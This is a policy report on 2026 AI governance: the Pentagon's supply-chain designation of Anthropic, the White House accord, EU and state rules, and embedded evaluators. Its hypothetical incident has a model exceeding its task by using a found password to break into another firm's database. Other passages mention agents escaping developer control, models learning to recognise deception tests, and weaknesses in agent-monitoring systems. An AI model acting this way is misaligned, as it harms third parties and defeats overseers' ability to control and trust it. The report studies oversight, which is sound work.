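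*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, sets out the majority's reasoning and criticises much of it. The majority held that FASCSA, unlike Section 3252, covers manipulation without malice. It found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered versions. The court also considered past cases in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them. Lin describes one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. The majority excused the lack of advance notice because the Iran war began within days of the dispute.

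The statutes' wording explains only part of the split, because the courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. The D.C. Circuit attributed the designation to the failed negotiations and found no causal connection to Anthropic's public statements. The panel had already described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus in its April order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces. The timing somewhat supports this reading, since Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public statement. Lin replied that the dispute had been in the newspapers since January, and that the department had accepted the same restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk. Michael's memo is also hard to reconcile with the majority's view, because it lists Anthropic's conduct in the press as a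 reason for the designation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing, she had called the department's actions a "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford's *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that such requests rarely succeed but think this one has a better chance than most. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.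 News outlets had reported no decision by the end of November, so the FASCSA designation was still in force at the start of December 2026. Contractors whose agreements include the relevant clauses may have to find and report any use of Anthropic's products in government work, and stop using them if the department tells them to.

### The case for leaving it to elected officials

When Trump cut Anthropic off, he wrote that the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints decide how the military fights. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said after the April ruling that military authority belongs to them, "not a tech company". Voters choose the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws on surveillance and war, and courts can hold officials to those laws. A company that adds its own restrictions limits an elected government beyond what the law requires, and voters cannot remove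 the company's chief executive.

Commanders also need to know in advance what their tools will do and whether they may use them. Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Even so, a commander who needs an exception during an attack cannot wait for a company to consider it.

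Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin gave this operational uncertainty too little weight. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Eastman (2026) also sides with the department in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, arguing that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that an "America First" think tank, in a brief opposing a rehearing, cited against Anthropic the company's own statements about the threat that frontier models pose to the world.

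The Pentagon also denied wanting the uses that Anthropic ruled out. Its spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said in February that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's terms would have mattered mainly in doubtful cases, such as when a drone loses its radio link and completes an attack that an officer began, or when a ship's defences fire on incoming aircraft faster than the crew can react. Under "any lawful use", the department's lawyers decide whether that is allowed, whereas Anthropic's terms would let the company claim that the department had broken the contract.

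The principle that officials decide how to use force does not by itself entitle them to compel a developer to sell, because they can buy from another company. Hegseth's threats went beyond that principle. Of his tools, only the Defense Production Act would have forced Anthropic to supply Claude on the government's terms. He never invoked it, so neither court had to decide whether it gives the government that power. His ban on commercial dealings would have left Anthropic free to refuse, but the company estimated that under the full sanctions it would lose at least half of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue.

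The surviving designation also excludes rather than compels, but exclusion puts strong pressure on a company that depends on defence work. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic objects that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether a logistics firm would become a supply-chain risk by refusing to send staff into a war zone without protection. The concern is reasonable because almost any software supplier could alter a later version of its product. If that ability is enough to justify a designation, the statute does little to limit whom the secretary may exclude.

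Thayer filed the only outside brief supporting the government before the panel ruled. Anthropic's backers included former service secretaries, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute.

Developers with large civilian businesses can better afford to refuse. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November at a valuation above $1 trillion while the FASCSA designation was in force. But Lin's suspension of the wider sanctions had been in place since March, so the listing is poor evidence that a company could survive all the sanctions together.

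### The case for a supplier's right to refuse

Anthropic claimed a right to decide which uses it would sell its product for, not a right to direct military operations. Part of the case for this is that a developer knows its model's limits, as an aircraft maker knows the speed at which a wing breaks. A customer might still reasonably accept the risk of flying that fast, but the maker does not have to sell the aircraft for that flight.

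The surveillance argument requires knowledge of law as well as engineering. Suppose an agency lawfully buys the location records of millions of phones. Until recently, it would have needed a huge number of analysts to work out who attends which church, clinic or political meeting. A model could do that for a whole city. The law may permit each step because the legislators who wrote it never expected anyone could combine them at that scale.

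A critic can accept all of this and still say that Congress should close the gap. When a company closes it by contract, unelected executives make a policy choice for the country, which Amodei admits makes him uncomfortable. A defender can reply that a company that refuses to take part in something does not stop others from doing it. Unlike a law, Anthropic's terms bound only customers who chose Claude, and the Pentagon remained free to find a more willing supplier.

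Whether such a refusal amounts to a veto depends mostly on how easily the customer can find a substitute. Hegseth said the department had many other vendors, and Anthropic could not stop anyone from using Claude after delivery. On those facts, Anthropic had no veto over defence policy. But replacing Claude took time, as the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove it and reportedly kept using it in a war. A developer would have far more leverage if it were the only one with a vital capability, and so would several leading developers if they all insisted on the same limits.

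In April, while the Pentagon was still defending its designation of Anthropic in court, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Claude Mythos, according to news reports cited by Lin. Michael himself called the model "a separate national security moment". State ownership would end a private developer's leverage, but it would also remove an outside check on the state.

Michael told CNBC on 20 November, in remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker, that Anthropic's terms prohibit using its software for battlefield management and weapons development, and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Terms that broad would prevent a military from using Claude for much of its work. The terms he described do not match the court record, in which Anthropic had given up all but two of the disputed restrictions by the time the talks broke down. Michael may have been describing other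 terms, but he did not say which.

Congress could settle much of the dispute by passing a law that restricts autonomous weapons or the bulk analysis of Americans' data. Every supplier's contract allowing "any lawful use" would then include those restrictions, and neither Hegseth nor Amodei would have to set them.

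## The White House accord and binding laws

Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, so federal policy consists of executive orders, voluntary promises and older statutes, such as the export rules that the Commerce Department used against Claude Fable 5. The European Union and several American states have written binding rules, and the Trump administration has spent the past year trying to override the state rules.

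### The accord of 29 September

President Trump met more than a dozen technology leaders at the White House on 29 September 2026. He and six of them then signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the accord covers today's models and its title does not imply that anyone has built an AI far beyond the best humans.

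Each company promised four layers of checks, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes almost in full. First, the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. This monitoring covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must also ensure that its models do not hack into systems. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any faults in it. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all three and makes sure that problems are addressed.

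The accord has no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company can therefore pick its own auditor and agree with that auditor on what to test. The signatories set no deadline and did not promise to publish the results.

When a reporter asked Trump whether the agreement bound anyone, he replied, "I think it's morally binding," according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). A signatory breaks no law by ignoring the accord. It may, however, violate consumer-protection law if it lies about complying, for example by telling customers that an outside auditor has checked its models when none has.

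Several guests left without signing, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, two Palantir executives and the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the text refers to companies "training and deploying" frontier models. Few companies train such models, but many deploy them, and a bank that builds an agent on Claude, for example, has made no commitment under the accord.

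President Biden brokered similar voluntary commitments in July and September 2023. The 2026 signatories also agreed to meet regularly and set standards together, which carries antitrust risk. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development, Crowell & Moring report, and regular meetings between competitors could give the plaintiffs more evidence.

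### Screening before release

Trump argues that companies should regulate themselves and that existing law enforcement covers the rest. "We automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI, all of that," he said at the White House, according to CBN's *Tech Leaders Agree to 'Self-Police' AI*. He has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, and has ruled out federal regulation even though OpenAI and others in the industry have asked for national rules. However, the accord he signed allows that turning its measures into law may make sense "over time".

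His administration does want to see the strongest models early. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a screening system. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials.

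The 30 days come before the partners get the model, so the government could see it well before the public does. But the screening covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot check whether the NSA set a sensible threshold.

An earlier draft had a 90-day window. Trump was due to sign it in late May but put it off after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, according to an account relayed by PPC Land. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the signed version.

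The order also contains a disclaimer that nothing in its section on screening authorises a compulsory licence for releasing a model. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed its licence requirement on Fable 5. The requirement is legally compatible with the order, because the disclaimer applies only to that section and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. But after export-control chief Jeffrey Kessler's warning about companies that withhold their models, the disclaimer offers little reassurance to a developer deciding whether to volunteer.

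### What the Super Intelligence Force has done

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), leads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator in the Anthropic dispute. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The June order had already made Bessent's department one of the agencies designing the screening system.

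The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its legal powers are unclear. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found that Trump's announcement did not specify the group's authority and that nothing released by then gave it a role in enforcing the accord. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that the group would look at existing law and at what Congress could do. His model was finance, where regulators worked with banks to develop ways of measuring risk.

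The Force is also supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. By mid-November, Clayton's job included drawing up "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", as quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*.

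The most visible development since October is the Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on 5 November, which serves as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the founding memo of 13 October. The task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommends enforcement priorities and advises on legislation. The memo focuses more on people who misuse AI, such as foreign agents, organised criminals and fraudsters, than on developers whose own models misbehave. The task force also absorbs the work of an AI task force that the department announced in January, after Trump had ordered one set up to challenge state AI laws.

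### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act applies directly in every member state. It covers any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Makers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have had duties under the Act since August 2025. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine them.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the main American bills. The developer must test such a model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

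The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints. To do the evaluation, it can require access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. It can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

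The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The €15 million figure sets the maximum fine only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because above that level 3 per cent of turnover is higher. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, even though 3 per cent of its turnover is only €3 million. When setting the actual fine, the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

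### The state laws

American states have moved faster than Congress. Crowell & Moring describe a wave of state laws that require developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also requires safety audits, which makes them a legal duty there rather than just a promise to the president.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California had already passed a law of this type, SB 53, in 2025. Two newer California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, create a process for validating AI auditors. SB 813 began in 2025 as a more ambitious plan. The state would have approved private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have received some protection against lawsuits.

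### One incident under three sets of rules

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion sells a model in Europe and the United States. A customer asks the model to repair a fault on a test server. While doing this, the model finds a password somebody left behind, uses it to enter another company's database and copies some files. Nobody gets hurt. The developer's staff discover the intrusion in their logs three days later.

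Under the accord, the staff who run the controls report to the board committee. The internal team must fix the fault, and the outside auditor may later examine why the controls failed. The accord doesn't require anyone to tell the government, the public or the company whose files the model copied, although other laws or contracts may. Only the developer can take the model out of service, and it faces no penalty for leaving the model running.

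Relying on the Justice Department, as Trump does, does not easily fill this gap. His June order tells prosecutors to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into computers, but the main federal hacking statute generally requires a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally. In this case, neither the customer nor the developer wanted the intrusion. Truthout's *Trump Rejects AI Regulation as Tech CEOs Sign Voluntary “Self-Policing” Accord* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked Trump in September who should answer for a crime committed by an AI agent, he did not reply and instead talked about the technology's new name.

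In Europe, the developer's lawyers would first ask whether the event was a "serious incident". The definition covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Copied files might qualify if they contained personal data. The developer must report a serious incident to the AI Office without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models allows five days from discovery to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Office could then demand the logs, test the model and, if it found a serious risk, have the model restricted or withdrawn.

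To impose the €600 million fine, the Commission would have to show that the developer had broken one of its duties, intentionally or through negligence. The intrusion alone would not be enough. The developer might, for example, have skipped the tests that would have revealed the behaviour, kept quiet about the incident or refused to give the inspectors access.

Illinois would require an audit, and the state laws generally require a report if the incident counts as critical. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, and counts a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The intrusion in this example might meet neither test. Plans, reports and audits also give a state information but not the power to shut down a model. To stop the model, a state would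 probably have to persuade a court, as California is trying to do in its case against OpenAI.

| | White House accord | EU AI Act | Illinois and other state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be told | The company's own board committee | The AI Office, if the incident is serious | State authorities, if the incident is critical; within 72 hours in New York |
| Who may inspect | An auditor the company chooses | The AI Office or experts it appoints | In Illinois, a safety auditor |
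| Who can stop the model | The company | The Commission, by having it restricted, withdrawn or recalled | A court, if the state sues |
| Penalty | None | Up to €600 million at this turnover | In New York, up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

New York's highest penalty is less than 0.02 per cent of this developer's turnover. A company of that size would probably worry more about the publicity and lawsuits that follow a report.

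In many of the 2026 incidents, the model never left the developer's own computers. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover a prototype like the one that helped break into Hugging Face. The accord does cover training, the stage at which OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody outside the company enforces it.

### The attempt to override state law

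A federal statute can pre-empt, or override, state laws that conflict with it. The technology industry has wanted such a statute for AI since at least 2025 but has not got one. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge these laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as pre-empted wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects to each step and argues that neither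 the president nor the FTC has the power to override state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

Butler has a strong argument, because an executive order directs federal officials and cannot repeal a state's law. But the administration has not always needed to win in court. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed making large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February, the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House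 Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law despite an industry request for a veto.

Congress is now debating how much states may regulate AI, rather than whether they may. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, opposed the three-year preemption. Fiefia told a panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI," according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

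In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, for developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: openness about risks, outside audits and incident reports. Those are the main subjects of the Illinois and New York laws.

Trahan published an outline of a different approach, which she calls "floor preemption", on 19 November. The federal rules would be a minimum, and states could keep laws that protect people better. If the federal law gave developers ten days to report an incident, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. Some laws would be harder to compare. If a state required faster reports but for fewer kinds of incident, somebody would have to decide whether its law was more protective than the federal one.

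Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Democrats won both chambers in November, so from January they can choose which bills come to a vote. But their 56 senators are four short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills, and neither majority is large enough to override a veto. A federal law on frontier models will therefore need some Republican votes and probably the signature of the president, who says he does not want such a law.

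### Speed, China and the choice of examiner

Supporters of voluntary rules say these take effect faster than laws. Sacks praised the accord as a new level of transparency that needed neither an act of Congress nor an international agreement "that could take years". Europe's experience supports him on timing, since the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine the maker of a general-purpose model until more than five years later. Companies can also update a voluntary standard as soon as a new model makes it useless.

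The accord was signed quickly, but it has no deadline, so it is unclear how soon it will change anything. Most of the signatories also had internal safety teams before September, so part of what they promised was to continue what they were already doing.

The other argument is that if American developers have to wait for permits while Chinese ones do not, the strongest models may end up under Beijing's influence. In his June order, Trump refuses to "stifle" innovation with burdensome regulation and speaks of American dominance in AI, even as his administration opens a dialogue on AI with Beijing. House Speaker Mike Johnson went further and called the fears about AI "a Chinese psy-op" (psychological operation), though he cited no evidence in the remarks CBN quotes.

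Competition can also be an argument for binding rules. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because rivals might carry on. If a law covered every American developer, Anthropic could no longer use domestic rivals as an excuse, though it could still point to Chinese ones.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding the state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. As Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes, the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The group's president, Matt Schruers, makes a better argument about the practical difficulty of complying. He told the December panel that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the data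 they could use to do it. Such conflicts are hardest for small companies.

Critics of the accord reply that it lets companies choose their own examiners. An auditor that depends on a developer for its fees has a reason to avoid harsh findings, and a developer that dislikes one auditor's questions can hire another. Without a common test, the developer can also agree to an easy one. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". Zuckerberg, whose company would be among those examined, called the accord a "significant positive step" in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

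The AI accord provides for a hired auditor and a board committee but, unlike the financial system in Clayton's comparison, no public body to check the auditor's work. Companies listed on American stock exchanges also choose and pay their auditors, but after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress set up a board in 2002 to register, inspect and discipline those auditors. The SEC, which Clayton later chaired, supervises that board. California's new process for validating auditors could fill part of the gap, but only for the audits that the state's laws cover.

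## Proposals to slow development under outside oversight

Between July and September 2026, well before the White House accord, some executives and staff at the leading developers called for more than voluntary checks. They asked for a way to slow AI development, mandatory national rules, and outside examiners based inside the companies.

Dario Amodei had already proposed outside oversight of AI models in June, in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which described political institutions as very slow. Until then, Anthropic had backed state laws that make developers disclose their safety practices. According to The Decoder's summary of the essay, Amodei now wanted qualified outsiders to test every frontier model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. A government agency could block or withdraw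 a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. The plan covers finished models and would not limit how fast a company builds the next one.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can easily predict how much this would speed up progress. They said that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for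 a way to slow AI*).

A government could grant that request without slowing development, because Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as being for use if a slowdown becomes necessary. Someone would still have to decide who may order a slowdown and on what evidence.

The letter had 1,134 signatures when it came out and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison. The signatories included Amodei, his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the "need" to slow down with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma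 as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This support from company leaders makes the letter more credible as a statement of what the companies would accept, but less useful as independent evidence of what their employees think.

### Amodei's three steps

On 9 September OpenAI called for binding federal rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Such rules would also apply to developers that do not sign letters or accords.

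Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" three days later. The news agency ANI describes the essay's three proposed steps in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies. They would then coordinate with one another on the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally.

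A single company can admit evaluators on its own, and Anthropic committed to doing so regardless of what its rivals did. Coordinating on pace requires rivals to agree, and global cooperation requires governments to take part. Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the companies pitch outside evaluators as a way to make development safe without slowing it. Evaluators do not slow development themselves, but they could support an agreement to slow down, which is of little use if nobody can see whether the other side is keeping it.

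### How an embedded evaluator works

In outside testing, a developer usually lets a group send prompts to a nearly finished model, and the group writes up what it finds. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that such groups often get limited access to the model and little information or time, all of which can make the results less reliable. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

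An embedded evaluator has continuing, employee-like access to a developer's staff and systems. If a new model passes a test for deception, an outside tester sees only that result. An embedded evaluator could open the checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, and find that the model had failed the same test until the developer began training it on similar questions. The model may then have learned to recognise the test rather than to stop deceiving people.

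Developers currently appoint their own evaluators, which experts told Reuters threatens the evaluators' independence. Under the terms that the nonprofit lab Transluce published in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each person the lab sends and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds for screening, but they still give OpenAI a say in who evaluates it.

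Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes independence among its requirements, meaning that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which supplies only computing, equipment and workspace. The nonprofit METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, which should make it easier to refuse a developer's terms. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consultancy that sells AI services to other businesses and so has more reason than a charity to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

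Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four evaluators, studies the internal workings of models, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator has an obvious conflict of interest if the company it evaluates might buy it, even when it declines.

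Under the terms the companies have described, evaluators can publish and complain but cannot halt a training run or a release. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. Since 2024, that committee has had the power to delay a release, so it could halt one in response to a bad report. At Anthropic, the company's own Responsible Scaling Officer still makes the final decision.

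Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". A bigger flaw in the comparison is that bank examiners work for public regulators, which can order a bank to change its conduct.

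### What was in place by December

Anthropic announced on 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's essay, that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI announced its four evaluators on 16 November, the day California sued it. Their terms differ considerably from METR's.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators get | What stays closed | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Findings without Anthropic's approval, subject to narrow redactions that METR can challenge in public |
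| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Anything OpenAI withholds for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons | Two reports, subject to redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, their raw written reasoning and selected internal tests | Anything beyond the agreed list, unless OpenAI approves a request | Results on released models only, subject to redactions |

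Judging by its own description of the access, Anthropic has kept the core of its promise with one evaluator. The others have less access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and the lowest includes the nonprofit SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report. Evaluators in that tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. The company says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

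METR's terms also followed hard bargaining. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. It had been reviewing such reports for a year, so these reviews do not by themselves show what the new access adds. There is better evidence that outsiders find problems the companies' staff have missed. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR reported in October on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research also found several new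 vulnerabilities.

OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise of employee-level access. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes a footnote in which OpenAI says METR's work there will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within that run but is not allowed to look for misbehaviour in others.

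OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the programme as a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company linking it to the White House accord, under which each signatory promised an outside assessment. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may well be meeting that commitment, but suspects the company of quietly dropping Altman's stronger pledge. He still welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

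The evaluators embedded at OpenAI are most restricted in their conversations with staff. Apollo Research, a lab that studies whether models secretly work against their developers, can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If other employees approach Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluators, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

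Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an approved engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend while agents were running. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report it. If OpenAI has not shared those logs and declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research calls this right to describe its own limits essential in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The right at least stops a company from presenting a restricted inspection as a complete one, though readers would still not learn that the monitoring system had been off.

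METR had proposed private interviews with staff, which would partly solve this problem, though employees might still hesitate to talk. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers speak out, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's latest firings show the risks of leaving companies to regulate themselves.

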